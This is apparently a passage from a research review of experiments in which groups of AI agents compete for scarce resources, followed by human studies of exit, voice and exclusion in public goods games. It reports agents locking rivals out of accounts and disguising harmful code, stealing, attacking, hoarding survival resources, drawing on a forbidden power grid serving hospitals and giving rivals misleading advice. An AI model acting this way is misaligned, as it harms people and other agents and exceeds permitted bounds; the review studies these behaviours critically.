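Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, had commercial models play a similar game. This time the models made the decisions themselves, knowing the capacity, the number of players and the scoring. The researchers ran the game 43 times with three or four agents, which couldn't communicate. With four agents and a capacity of two, larger models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds, and smaller models such as Claude 3 Haiku did so in 53.8%. Random requests would have overloaded it in 31.25%.

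Both kinds of model did badly, but size may not explain the difference between them. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that the runs also varied in the agents' assigned personalities and in how randomness was added to their decisions. Personality clearly mattered. With three agents and a capacity of one, groups of "optimists" overloaded the resource 89% of the time, compared with 25% for groups of cautious agents. Random requests would have overloaded it 25.9% of the time, so the cautious agents did about as well as chance.

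Mori and Johnson attribute the overload mainly to similar reasoning, which makes agents act in step. But their own measurements suggest that agents in the single-personality groups simply shared a tendency to request access far too often. Their requests hardly rose and fell together. Three agents that independently made requests 80% of the time would overload a capacity of one in about 90% of rounds, close to the result for optimists.

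The paper also describes three "tribes", called aggressive, conservative and opportunistic. A statistical program found these categories by grouping 154 agents from different runs by behavior, so members of a tribe had not necessarily met or sided with each other. The figures for the large-model runs with four agents are hard to reconcile with the main result. In those runs, 19 of 20 agents fell into the aggressive category, whose members took part in an overload in only 20.6% of rounds on average. If those runs overloaded a capacity of two in 72.5% of rounds, the average agent would have taken part in an overload in more than half of all rounds.

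### Current models making the same choice

Better evidence on identical reasoning comes from models released in 2026. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had agents submit computing jobs to two servers before a deadline. Each agent was responsible only for its own job. In the main test, server A had just recovered from a failure and could handle six jobs, while server B could handle two. Nine jobs remained with one round to go, and all nine agents read the same record showing that A was working again.

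The group could have completed eight jobs by sending, for example, seven agents to server A and two to the smaller server, B. But agents running on four of the five models nearly all chose A, so A completed six jobs and B usually completed none. Over 24 groups, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Haiku 5.5 each sent all 216 of their requests to A. Claude Opus 5.5 sent 212 to A and refused to answer the other four times. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite sent most of its requests to B and completed 4.9 jobs on average. If each agent had chosen at random, with a 74% chance of picking A, the group would have completed 7.4 on average.

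When the other eight agents choose A, an agent that joins them has a six-in-nine chance of finishing its job, while one that chooses B is certain to finish. Selfishness therefore doesn't explain the crowding. A lack of information about competition doesn't fully explain it either, because Claude Haiku 5.5 still chose A every time when the researchers told it that nine agents remained. Sol and Opus chose alike even though they had some time to reason before answering.

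Sol's and Gemini's groups completed more jobs when the researchers added a different random number to each agent's prompt without saying what it was for. Sol's groups went from 6 completed jobs to 7.4, and Gemini's from 4.9 to 7.4. In a follow-up test, Sol's groups completed 7.3 jobs when the nine agents had different numbers and 5.1 when they all had the same one. Each number appeared equally often in both conditions, and the total share of requests going to A hardly changed. Different numbers led some agents in a group to choose A and others B, while agents with a shared number tended to make the same choice. The numbers had no effect on Haiku.

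Information about other agents could also cause crowding. In an earlier test, both servers worked normally, and groups of 16 agents running on GPT-6 Luna could see how many requests each server had received. In all 12 groups, every agent first chose the larger server. The ten agents it turned away all moved to the smaller one, and the eight that still hadn't finished all moved back. Jobs finished sooner when the researchers hid the request counts, because the rejected agents mostly tried the larger server again.

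Crowding onto one server matters only when demand exceeds that server's capacity. When Ezaki and colleagues reduced the number of jobs to six, or gave the agents another round, the agents could all choose server A without harm. When capacity was scarce, the same habit made the group fail, though the agents were no more hostile.

Anthropic's agents flooded a job queue, making 2.4 million requests for 117 accepted jobs in one run. Anthropic's explanation is that agents with the same model and similar contexts take similar actions, so they all adopt the same bad strategy. The agents' incentives probably contributed too, and may have mattered as much. An agent that slowed down might have lost its place to those that kept asking, which would have given each agent little reason to stop. In the two-server test, by contrast, an agent would have gained by doing something different from the rest. Anthropic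 suggests giving agents a forum where they can agree on rules, but expects the forum's success to depend on the model and its instructions.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues, in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, also studied agents competing for resources such as computing power and market share. In these and other group tasks, agents often conformed or coordinated in ways that resembled collusion, although nobody had told them to. Neither pattern by itself makes a group corrosive, but Huang and colleagues conclude that safeguards designed for individual agents can't prevent these problems.

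Anthropic produced hostility in a different experiment, using three copies of one model. Each copy had instructions to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none of them knew at first that the others existed. They soon assumed that the others were deliberately obstructing them. They locked each other out of accounts, wrote scripts that kept shutting down each other's work, and disguised harmful code as a rival's. More computing capacity wouldn't have ended the conflict, because the finished program could be in only one language, just as only one group of boys at Robbers Cave could win the knives.

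The agents also had the means to fight, including administrator access to the shared machine. Outcomes varied greatly between models. Most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent forcing the others out or with no settlement, while 98% of runs with Claude Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In many of the peaceful runs, the agents worked out that their rivals were following conflicting instructions, removed their harmful code and asked a human to decide.

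## AI agents that must compete to survive

In a survival simulation, an agent that runs out of energy shuts down, and agents can often attack, rob or sabotage each other as well as take too much. This tests more directly than a fishing game whether scarcity makes agents turn on each other. The results so far are mixed. Some models do more harm when supplies are short, but the choice of model matters more than scarcity, and small changes to the instructions can matter as much as scarcity does.

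In the basic design, each agent has a store of energy, food or power, and the software takes some of it away every turn. Finding food or finishing a job refills the store, and the software removes any agent whose store reaches zero. An agent that starts with $E$ units, loses $u$ units a turn and never refills its store lasts $E/u$ turns. Researchers can create scarcity by giving agents less at the start, taking more from them each turn, or putting less food in the world.

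Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put agents in a simulation based on Sugarscape, a classic model in which simple programs compete for resources on a grid. Staying put uses one unit of energy per turn, moving uses two, and reaching an energy source gives 50. An agent can also give energy to a neighbour, or kill the neighbour and take its energy.

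Masumori and Ikegami explained these rules to their agents but didn't tell them to stay alive. Several other designers made survival an explicit goal.

### Five towns with the same laws

In May 2026, the company Emergence AI presented *Emergence World*, in which Akkil and colleagues ran five copies of a simulated town for 15 days, with ten agents in each. Four towns each used a single model, and the fifth used a mixture. Every town had the same jobs, such as engineer and conflict mediator, and the same laws against theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding. Agents had to earn energy to stay alive. They could propose new rules, which needed 70% approval. They had at least 120 tools, including some for punching, intimidation and arson, so they could break the law.

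| Model | Crimes | What happened to the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | All ten survived |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | Crime was still rising when the run ended |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | All died after about four days |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | All died within seven days |
| Mixed | 352 | Seven died |

The crime totals are misleading because the towns lasted for different lengths of time. Grok's town had far fewer crimes than Gemini's, but both averaged about 46 a day. In the mixed town, crime levelled off when seven of the ten agents died. Akkil and colleagues suggest that mixing models may have limited the escalation, but three survivors would probably commit fewer crimes than ten agents anyway.

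The company changed the model and kept the energy rules the same, so the study can't show that scarcity caused the crime. The company could test this by running Gemini 3 Flash again in a town with plenty of energy. If those agents still committed 46 crimes a day, scarcity would be a poor explanation. The GPT-5-mini town shows that a deadly shortage doesn't have to produce violence. *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest* (Angelo, 2026) reports that the agents in that town forgot to prioritise their own survival.

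The researchers explained the crimes differently, telling Live Science (*AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*) that the agents had enough time to develop distinct personalities. Time may have mattered in Gemini's town, but Grok's agents committed their 183 crimes in about four days. Akkil and colleagues ran each version several times and report a consistent overall pattern. The figures come from one run they considered representative, and they don't claim that the results show what caused the agents' behavior.

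Claude agents committed no crimes when they lived only with each other, but they turned to theft and intimidation in the mixed town, where they lived with other models. The roles, laws and energy rules were the same, so the presence of other models is the obvious explanation. This comparison comes close to showing that interaction, rather than the model alone, makes agents harm each other.

Akkil and colleagues think the Claude agents may have learned bad norms from the others in order to compete or survive. But an agent that steals after being robbed may be retaliating, or trying to replace what it lost. Theft could also have made energy scarcer for the Claude agents in the mixed town than for those in the all-Claude town, even though the rules were the same. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know who attacked first and how much energy each Claude agent had when it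 broke the law.

### Raising the cost of a turn

Pasichnyk (2026) varied scarcity in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, which is named after a theory, based on experiments with mice in 1908, that performance is best under moderate stress. Sixteen agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet lived on a grid of 81 squares, where they could gather food, trade, train, rest or attack another agent on the same square. Pasichnyk kept the amount of food that grew each turn the same and varied the upkeep, the food that each agent had to give up per turn.

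| Upkeep | Total actions | Attacks | Attacks per 100 actions | Completed trades | Trades per 100 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 648 | 76 | 11.7 | 11 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 537 | 63 | 11.7 | 12 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 419 | 61 | 14.6 | 29 | 6.9 |
| 6 | 308 | 39 | 12.7 | 16 | 5.2 |
| 7 | 201 | 19 | 9.5 | 8 | 4.0 |

A second run at an upkeep of 2 had 85 attacks and 12 trades. Attacks fell from 76–85 to 39 as upkeep rose from 2 to 6, but living agents stayed about as aggressive. Agents died sooner at the higher upkeep, so fewer were left to attack. Each living agent takes one action per turn, and total actions fell by 52% while attacks fell by 49%. The drop in attacks is therefore not evidence that scarcity makes agents more peaceful.

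The survivors may even have become more willing to fight. An agent can attack only when it shares a square with another, and a few survivors on 81 squares should meet less often than sixteen agents would. Counting attacks per meeting would show whether their willingness to fight increased.

Trade peaked at an upkeep of 5, and the peak remains after adjusting for the number of actions. Pasichnyk attributes this to agents being under enough pressure to look for help but living long enough to get it. At an upkeep of 7, agents tried to trade even more often, but fewer than half of their attempts succeeded. Attacks per action also peaked at an upkeep of 5. Moderate scarcity may simply have made agents deal with each other more, in both friendly and hostile ways.

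These results are uncertain because every level except level 2 was run only once. Pasichnyk points out that the two runs at that level had nearly the same number of trades, which suggests little random variation. But the appendix lists two test runs on an earlier version of the software, both with the same upkeep and number of food sources. One had 37 trades and 58 attacks, while the other had 4 trades and 10 attacks, even though it lasted longer. If such similar runs can differ this much, one run with 29 trades is weak evidence of a peak.

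Some other early runs suggest that scarcity increases aggression. With the number of food sources fixed, attacks rose from 6 to 16 to 22 as upkeep went from 0 to 1 to 2. Seven or eight agents survived each time, so deaths can't easily explain the change. When Pasichnyk kept the upkeep at 2 but cut the number of food and token sources, there were 33 attacks. These too were single runs, but they matter because they include milder conditions than the main series, where 12 or 13 of the 16 agents died even at the easiest level.

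Pasichnyk also ran a version in which agents competed for mates and food was easy to get. No agent attacked another, and agents spent some of their tokens on messages. This fits the idea that rivalry is less dangerous when nobody's survival depends on it. But the run also had a smaller grid, new actions and fewer turns, so it is unclear why there were no attacks.

### Two agents and no food

Masumori and Ikegami tested a more extreme shortage. They put two agents next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no energy sources. An agent that killed its neighbour at once and then stood still could extend its remaining time from 20 turns to 40, but it would still die without outside help.

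The results depended heavily on the model. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50%, and the other five models never attacked. Of those five, Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3% of trials, while GPT-4.1 never shared. The percentages are all multiples of one sixth, so each model probably had six trials, which would mean GPT-4o attacked in five.

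Some agents warned their victims. One wrote, "I am forced to attack due to my low energy. No hard feelings." In its reasoning, the agent also mentioned that the other agent had attacked it before, so it may have attacked out of both need and retaliation.

The authors conclude that some models have a survival instinct that emerges under extreme scarcity. But they didn't test the same two agents side by side with plenty of food. The nearest comparison is a much larger simulation with up to 60 agents and energy sources that grow back. In that simulation, GPT-4o agents often shared energy and occasionally attacked. This is consistent with scarcity making GPT-4o more violent, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to measure the effect of scarcity.

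The wording of the instructions also mattered. When the researchers added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game", GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83.3% (five of six trials) to 16.7% (one of six). With so few trials, a difference at least this large would appear by chance about 8% of the time if the sentence had no effect. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped attacking, and Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked as often as before. The energy supply was zero in every case, so scarcity can't explain these changes. Pasichnyk, by contrast, told agents they were in a "survival arena", which could itself suggest fighting.

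In a separate experiment, Masumori and Ikegami tested how an agent responds to danger when it has no rival. They asked it to fetch treasure, and the route was either safe or crossed a poisonous area that the agent was told was lethal. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku always went for the treasure when the route was safe, but in only a third of trials when it was poisonous. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 went every time on both routes.

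Models that avoided death were not consistently more likely to attack others. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually avoided the poison, yet gave energy away when it had almost none left. Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the poison whenever the researchers asked it to, but attacked its neighbour in half of the trials. Research on people also gives reason to separate the effects of a threat from those of a rival, and explaining agents' behaviour by a single "survival instinct" would miss that difference. The results also don't fit well with the claim that larger models are more aggressive, since GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked.

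### Taking power that nobody needs

The most repeated test of scarcity is DECIDE-SIM, from *SURVIVAL AT ANY COST?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025). Four copies of one model try to last 13 turns, which takes 12.5 units of power each. At the lowest supply level, each agent starts with 10 units and they share a battery that holds another 10, so all four can survive if each takes 2.5. At the two higher levels, each agent starts with 15 or 30 units, which is already enough to survive.

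There is also a forbidden source, a power grid that supplies 10 units at a time. According to the instructions, the grid serves hospitals and homes, and using it harms people and is a major ethical violation. Mohammadi and Yavari tested each of 11 models ten times at each level of supply. The table shows how often, on average, groups used the grid for six of those models.

| Model | 30 units each | 15 units each | 10 units each |
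|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.7 | 34.3 | 36.0 |
| o4-mini | 26.6 | 30.8 | 34.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 19.7 | 27.6 | 31.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 70B | 18.0 | 23.2 | 21.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.9 | 5.9 | 8.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Five of the 11 models changed their behavior significantly with supply. Scarcity clearly increased grid use for Gemini 2.0 Flash, o4-mini and Qwen 2.5 72B. DeepSeek used the grid most at the middle supply level. Gemini Flash 1.5 8B went only from never using it to using it about once per run. Scarcity made no significant difference for the other six models.

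The agents' need for power explains very little of their use of the grid. Even at the lowest supply, one visit would give each agent far more power than it lacked. Four visits would therefore be enough for the whole group, but Gemini 2.0 Flash groups made 36. They made almost 25 even when every agent started with more than twice the power it needed.

The agents' written reasoning suggests that some misjudged their situation. In one Gemini run, an agent with 13 units of power wrote that it needed more to survive the next 11 turns, although each turn used only one unit. Three turns later, it called 16 units "dangerously low". It may have treated survival as a reason to collect as much power as possible, without working out how much was enough. The instructions made survival the agents' primary goal at every level of supply, so agents could act as if power were scarce when it wasn't.

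Adding a few sentences about feelings to the instructions reduced Gemini 2.0 Flash's grid use more than tripling its supply did. At the lowest supply level, the researchers told the agents that using the grid would make them feel guilty and that giving or receiving power would make them feel connected to the group. Grid use fell from 36.0 to 8.5, compared with 24.7 when the agents had 30 units each and the ordinary instructions. For Qwen 2.5 72B, either change reduced grid use to around 20.

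The harm in DECIDE-SIM falls on people outside the group, so even the worst of these groups wasn't corrosive in the sense used here. But most models never transferred power to another agent, even though the rules allowed it. The Claude 3.5 Haiku agents almost never drew power from the grid, and only 45% of them survived at the lowest supply, although dividing the battery equally would have saved them all. Like many of the fishing groups, they failed without obvious hostility.

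### Starving with food left

Counting deaths can also make a shortage look worse than it is. *Survival Games* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) simulated a robot, its owner and a third person trapped in a town with 15 units of food each and no further supplies. Everyone had to eat three units a day to stay healthy, so the food should have lasted five days. Five models played the robot, in three runs each.

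On average, the robots died after 1.3 to 3.3 days because they ate too little, even though they still had 8 to 12 units of food. A robot running on DeepSeek-R1 averaged 4.33 ethical violations per run, while the other models averaged less than one. Most of DeepSeek-R1's violations were spying, which could include watching someone for a chance to get extra food. None of the robots stole or physically harmed anyone.

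In another version, the software automatically fed starving agents from their own stores. The agents lived for six or seven days, and none of the four models tested committed a violation under the ordinary instructions. DeepSeek-R1 stopped spying, even though the agents started with the same amount of food as before. There were too few runs to know whether the automatic feeding caused these changes.

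Chen and colleagues also ran a test in which the robot had no food, its owner had 10 units and the other person had 100. They ran it ten times with each model and recorded only the robot's plan for the first day. DeepSeek-R1's plans contained 36 violations, including 17 thefts. GPT-o4-mini's contained two thefts, and DeepSeek-V3's contained none.

DeepSeek-R1 hadn't stolen under the ordinary instructions when everyone started with equal supplies, so its plans are some of the clearest evidence that need can lead an agent to steal. But the robot was poor in a town where someone else was rich, so inequality may have mattered as much as hunger. The simulation's planning instructions also made avoiding death the top priority and stated that robbing or stealing was possible. Adding an ethical instruction eliminated all violations, even though the robot's food supply stayed at zero.

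### Changing what agents want

Because instructions can matter so much, Hansen and colleagues gave agents either a selfish goal or a shared one in *The Energy Society*. Five small models played together for 30 rounds, and the researchers ran each version five times.

Larger models pay more energy for the text they generate. A model that generates $T$ tokens (short pieces of text) and has $S$ billion parameters pays

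$$0.015 \times T \times \sqrt{S}.$$

A model with four billion parameters uses 30 units of energy to write 1,000 tokens, and one with nine billion uses 45. Agents earn energy by answering multiple-choice questions worth 200, 500 or 800 units. If several agents answer the same question correctly, they split the reward. A donation can restart an agent that has shut down.

In the main version, agents with selfish goals never donated energy. With a shared goal, the agent running on Gemma4-E4B spent 29% of its actions on donations, mostly to keep the two largest models going. That agent never shut down under the selfish goal, but it shut down in two of the five runs under the shared goal.

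This generosity did little for overall survival. Out of a possible 150 rounds per run, the five agents were active for a combined 109 with selfish goals and 112 with a shared goal. The shared goal mainly helped less efficient agents survive longer, while efficient ones survived for fewer rounds. Total survival therefore doesn't show how differently the agents treated each other under the two goals.

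Hansen and colleagues created scarcity by cutting the number of questions from 12 to 6 per round. In the selfish version, clashes in which agents chose the same question rose from 12.8 to 17.2 per run. But the combined number of active rounds fell only slightly, from 109 to 106. The researchers suggest that a shorter list may have made it easier to choose. The shortage was also mild, because five agents attempting one question each per round could still all choose different ones from a list of six.

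In a separate experiment with the full 12 questions, agents could spend 10 units to make a question worthless to everyone. They did this only four times in all runs, and every case involved Qwen3-8B pursuing a selfish goal. Sabotage also used up the agent's turn, which could have earned it as much as 800 units. Hansen and colleagues didn't test sabotage when questions were scarce.

Selfish agents gave each other worse advice. Before each round, every agent recommended an action to all the others, and selfish agents more often sent several rivals to the same question while avoiding it themselves. This could have been a way to hurt competitors without using up a turn. It could also have been careless planning, since these agents had no reason to care how the others did.

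In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma and colleagues warned AI agents that one would win and the loser would disappear. The warning made the agents' answers worse and more boastful. The researchers checked the claims in each answer against search results and scored them from 0 (false) to 1 (true). The average score fell from 0.28 to 0.10 on research questions and from 0.50 to 0.26 on social issues. On difficult factual questions, the share of correct answers fell only from 24% to 20%. The instructions also told the agents that completing the task was their first priority, but competing seems to have got in the way.

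Agents became less hostile when a neutral outside judge commented on the quality of their answers after each round, even though the prize and the threat remained. The combined score for boasting, alarmism, insults and flattery fell from 1.18 to 0.71 on social issues and from 1.15 to 0.55 on research questions. The answers also became more factual. But on the difficult factual questions, accuracy fell further, to 10%, perhaps because the judge's comments discouraged agents from trying unusual guesses. A judge that favoured particular agents encouraged flattery.

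Agents could also act as judges by voting for the worst answer. This reduced competitive behavior overall, but the votes contained more insults and more attempts to blame rivals as rounds passed and agents dropped out. Rivalry therefore seems to do more harm when agents get no useful feedback on their work, or when they have to eliminate each other. Ma and colleagues didn't vary the supply of any resource, so their experiment can't show what scarcity adds to this rivalry.

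### Does harm rise as supplies fall?

These experiments mostly measure different things, so their results can differ without contradicting each other. In the survival auction of *ALYMPICS* (2023), agents bid more when resources were scarcer, and fewer of them survived. A winning bid deprives a rival, but a careful buyer would also bid more in a shortage. In DECIDE-SIM, scarcity led some models to do more harm to outsiders but had no clear effect on most. *TerraLingua* found the most aggression when food was plentiful.

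Pasichnyk's results are the most relevant because agents could attack each other and the researcher varied how much food they needed. Attacks increased when the food requirement rose from zero to a low level. Once conditions were deadly, the total number of attacks fell sharply, but the number per action stayed roughly level. Perhaps a little scarcity gives agents something to fight over, while greater scarcity kills them before they can fight much. There are too few runs to confirm this, but it would explain why studies that count attacks can reach the opposite conclusion from studies that adjust for deaths.

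Differences between models are much larger than the effects of scarcity. At the lowest supply in DECIDE-SIM, average grid use ranged from 0.1 for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Changing the supply shifted any one model's average by at most about 12. Models also differed in the two-agent experiment, where GPT-4o usually attacked and Claude 3.5 Haiku usually shared under the same shortage. A model's training may determine whether it responds to scarcity with violence.

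The experiments that varied the supply of resources and gave agents a clear way to do serious harm used models from 2024 and 2025, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o-mini, so it is risky to apply their results to newer models. *Emergence World* included newer models, but they all faced the same energy rules.

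## Why being able to leave matters in human groups

People who can leave a group don't have to put up with the worst it does to them, and the threat of leaving can make the others behave better. In experiments, the threat works best when a departure hurts the people left behind. There is much less evidence on whether people treat each other worse because nobody can leave. Most research on confined people has no comparison group that was free to leave.

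### Leaving and objecting

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with a firm, a club or a country can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or try to change it from inside by complaining, negotiating or protesting, which he called voice. Exit pushes a firm to improve because customers who notice that a product has got worse buy elsewhere, and managers who see sales falling try to fix the problem. Hirschman thought this worked best when some customers left quickly and others were slow to react, because a firm that loses everyone at once has no time to recover.

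Exit can also remove the people who would have objected. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railway, whose service stayed poor even though it had to compete with trucks. The customers who cared most about good service switched to trucks, so the railway lost its most persistent critics. The government covered the railway's losses, so managers had little reason to care. In the same way, a struggling public school may get worse when the parents who care most about quality move their children to private schools.

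In Hirschman's account, loyalty makes people stay and complain when they could have left. He concluded that people who can leave easily are less willing to complain, but their complaints are more effective. An employee with another job offer, for example, is harder to ignore than one with nowhere to go. Some groups, such as criminal gangs and ruling parties in one-party states, suppress both leaving and complaining.

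Preventing members from leaving therefore has two opposite effects. Victims lose their bargaining power, but the members most likely to object have to stay. The prediction that groups become more corrosive when nobody can leave depends on the lost bargaining power mattering more.

### A game that people can decline

In an ordinary public goods game, everyone has to play. Hauert, De Monte and colleagues (2002), in *Volunteering as Red Queen Mechanism for Co-operation in Public Goods Games*, let people stay out. In their model, $N$ people drawn at random from a large population receive an offer to play. Contributors join and pay one coin into the pot, free-riders join and pay nothing, and "loners" decline and receive a fixed income $\sigma$. If $S$ people join, $n_c$ of them contribute and the pot grows by a factor of $r$, the payoffs are

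$$P_{\text{free-rider}} = \frac{r\,n_c}{S}, \qquad P_{\text{contributor}} = \frac{r\,n_c}{S} - 1, \qquad P_{\text{loner}} = \sigma.$$

Anyone who joins and finds nobody else there also receives $\sigma$. The model assumes that $0 < \sigma < r - 1$, so staying out is better than joining a group of free-riders but worse than joining a group of contributors.

Suppose there are five people, the pot triples and a loner earns one coin. If all five join and contribute one coin each, the pot grows to 15 coins, and each person gets three back for a net gain of two. If all five join and nobody contributes, they get nothing. The table shows the results when all five join but only some contribute.

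| Contributors among the five | Contributor's payoff | Free-rider's payoff | Income from staying out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | – | 1 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1 |
| 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 0 | – | 0 | 1 |

Being able to leave limits exploitation because nobody has to accept less than one coin. With three or fewer contributors, each contributor would have done better by staying out. With only one, even the free-riders would have done better by staying out, because there is too little to exploit.

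Contributing becomes worthwhile again once most people stay out, because those who still join end up in small groups. In a group of two, each coin a player contributes returns 1.5 coins to that player, so contributing is profitable whatever the other player does. In a group of three, each coin returns one coin, and in larger groups it returns less than one.

A free-rider still earns more than a contributor in the same group, but contributors can earn more on average across all groups. Hauert and colleagues illustrate this with two groups of ten, with contributions multiplied by five. In one group, eight contributors earn 3 each and two free-riders earn 4 each. In the other, two contributors earn nothing and eight free-riders earn 1 each. Contributors average 2.4 and free-riders 1.6, because most contributors are in the higher-earning group.

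This advantage doesn't last, because people copy whoever is earning more. Contributing spreads and fewer people stay out, so the groups get larger and free-riding again earns more than contributing. Free-riders then multiply until staying out is the best choice, and the cycle restarts. The cycle can go on forever if the multiplier is above two. With a lower multiplier, cooperation appears only in short bursts between long periods in which most people stay out.

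Over a full cycle, all three kinds of player earn the loner's income on average, which is one coin in the example and the same as they would have earned without the game. That is better than the zero they would get if everyone had to play and ended up free-riding, but only half of what lasting cooperation would give them.

Cooperation lasts longer when people interact only with their neighbours. In this version, when people could opt out for a loner's income of one coin, contributors survived whenever the multiplier was above two. When everyone had to play, it had to be above about 3.9. But at low multipliers, the average payoff fell below the loner's income, so people would have been better off without the game.

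*Interplay of Reward and Size of Groups* (2024) finds that the cycles appear only for certain multipliers and when the membership of each group keeps changing, so a fixed team may behave differently. Loners in this model also decline to join before they know who else is in the group, so their choice differs from that of a mistreated member who wants to leave.

### When the option isn't enough

*Exit rights open complex pathways to cooperation* (Shen, Jusup and colleagues, 2020) studies a game between two players. Two cooperators earn one point each. A free-rider who meets a cooperator earns more than one point and leaves the cooperator with nothing, while two free-riders get nothing. A player who exits always receives a small payoff.

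If anyone can meet anyone and each pair plays only once, the whole population ends up exiting, however little exiting earns them. Exit supports cooperation only if the players meet repeatedly or have reputations. Free-riders earn nothing from each other, so exiting is better than staying among them. Repetition or reputation makes cooperation worthwhile, and once the free-riders have gone, cooperating also earns more than exiting.

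This seems to contradict Hauert and colleagues, whose players have no memory and no reputation. The results probably differ because of what happens when others leave. In the group game, a contributor who finds nobody to play with still gets the loner's income, and those who remain can form a small group in which contributing is worthwhile. A cooperator in the two-player game gets nothing when their partner exits.

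Reputation can raise cooperation in the group game too. Podder, Righi and Pancotto (2021), in *Reputation and Punishment sustain cooperation in the Optional Public Goods Game*, first simulated the game without reputation. Players cooperated about 20% of the time, free-rode about 20% and stayed out about half. Cooperation rose to about 40% when staying out damaged a player's reputation less than free-riding did. Most of the new cooperation came from players who would otherwise have stayed out.

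Punishment without reputation had the opposite effect when players could punish anyone, including those who stayed out. Cooperation fell and even more players stayed out. Being able to leave is worth less if others can punish a person for leaving. Podder and colleagues point to earlier work in which cooperators who punished free-riders did well as long as nobody could punish the players who stayed out.

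Shen and colleagues took their idea from a dispute about the Chinese famine of 1958 to 1962. The economist Justin Yifu Lin argued in 1990 that collective farming got worse when the government made membership compulsory. In his account, farmers had been discouraged from shirking because others might leave and break up the collective, and compulsory membership removed that restraint. Other economists have disputed the theory, and the government changed much else at the same time, including banning private cooking.

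### Experiments on leaving

Orbell and Dawes (1993) let people decline to play a single-round game in which each player could cooperate or exploit the other. This raised cooperation and total earnings. One explanation is that people expect others to be like themselves. Cooperators therefore expect their partner to cooperate and choose to play, while people who plan to exploit their partner expect to be exploited and stay out.

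*Entry or Exit?* (Nosenzo and Tufano, 2015) tested whether it matters at what point people can opt out. Two strangers each had 20 tokens. Each token was worth three points to its owner if kept, or two points to each player if contributed. Each player earned 80 points if both contributed everything and 60 if neither contributed anything.

In one version, everyone had to play. In the entry version, players could opt out before the game started. In the exit version, they could opt out after contributing and seeing what the other player had contributed. If either player opted out, both received 61 points.

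Players contributed an average of 22% of their tokens when they had to play and 47% when they could withdraw afterwards. The share who contributed nothing fell from 43% to 25%. When players could instead stay out beforehand, those who played still contributed 22%. Nosenzo and Tufano then raised the payment for staying out to 70 points, in case 61 was too low to attract the pessimists. Only half of the players then took part, but contributions stayed at 22%. These results conflict with Orbell and Dawes's, and Nosenzo and Tufano suggest that details of the two designs may explain the difference.

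Withdrawal works as a threat because a free-rider can lose a lot from it. If one player contributes all 20 tokens and the other keeps everything, the contributor earns 40 points and the free-rider 100. If the contributor withdraws, the contributor gains 21 points and the free-rider loses 39. Players withdrew mainly to retaliate against free-riders, and others seem to have anticipated this.

But the option also made contributing safe, because a disappointed contributor could always get 61 points. Some people may have contributed more for that reason. Leaving a real group rarely undoes what has happened. An employee who quits, for example, doesn't get back the years spent with a bad employer. The 47% also includes contributions that players later withdrew, so the groups received less than that.

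Leaving is a weaker threat when the group can easily replace whoever leaves. In *Mobility and Cooperation*, Ehrhart and Keser (1999) had 90 students play in ten populations of nine. The students started in groups of three and played 30 rounds. Before each round after the first, they could join another group or start a new one for five units of money, half of what they would earn in a round by keeping all their tokens. They could see each group's past contributions.

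Students moved about 41 times per population. Generous groups attracted new members, but then contributions fell and the groups began to break up. Heavy contributors left for smaller groups while their own was still large, and free-riders followed once those smaller groups had grown. The two types moved about equally often. Of the 32 students who founded a new group, 21 contributed everything in the first round, although nobody else was there to benefit. Ehrhart and Keser interpret this as a signal to other cooperators.

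On average, the students contributed just over half of their tokens, but there was no comparison group whose members could not leave. *Mobile Social Dilemmas in an Experiment* later varied how easily people could move, using 40 groups. Easier movement made groups grow and break up faster but did not change the level of cooperation. Cooperators could escape a bad group for a while, but free-riders could also move into their next one.

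A good alternative outside the group may also matter. *Voluntary participation and cooperation in a collective-good game* reports that contributions recovered over time only when the payoff for leaving was high enough. However, Shen and colleagues describe an experiment in which an exit option raised the share of cooperators among those who stayed but lowered the total amount of cooperation because so many people left.

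These experiments all measure contributions, and failing to contribute is a mild form of harm. None let players steal from or abuse each other, so they are only indirect evidence about corrosive groups.

### Throwing someone out

Exit protects a person from the group. Expulsion also ends a person's membership, but the other members make the decision, which gives them power over that person. A group can have exit without expulsion, or the reverse.

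The threat of expulsion can make people cooperate. In *Cooperation under the Threat of Expulsion in a Public Goods Experiment* (Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman, 2005), players voted on whom to remove, and contributions rose to nearly 100%. The threat here targets free-riders, whereas a cooperator who leaves can also hurt other cooperators.

Expelling free-riders works only if it happens early enough, according to the model in *Early exclusion leads to cyclical cooperation in repeated group interactions* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022). In the model, some contributors also pay to watch the others and expel free-riders at a set round. In the main example, groups of five play ten rounds on average and the pot triples each time. The paper's formula implies that expulsion has to happen by about the eighth round, before free-riders gain so much that free-riding takes over.

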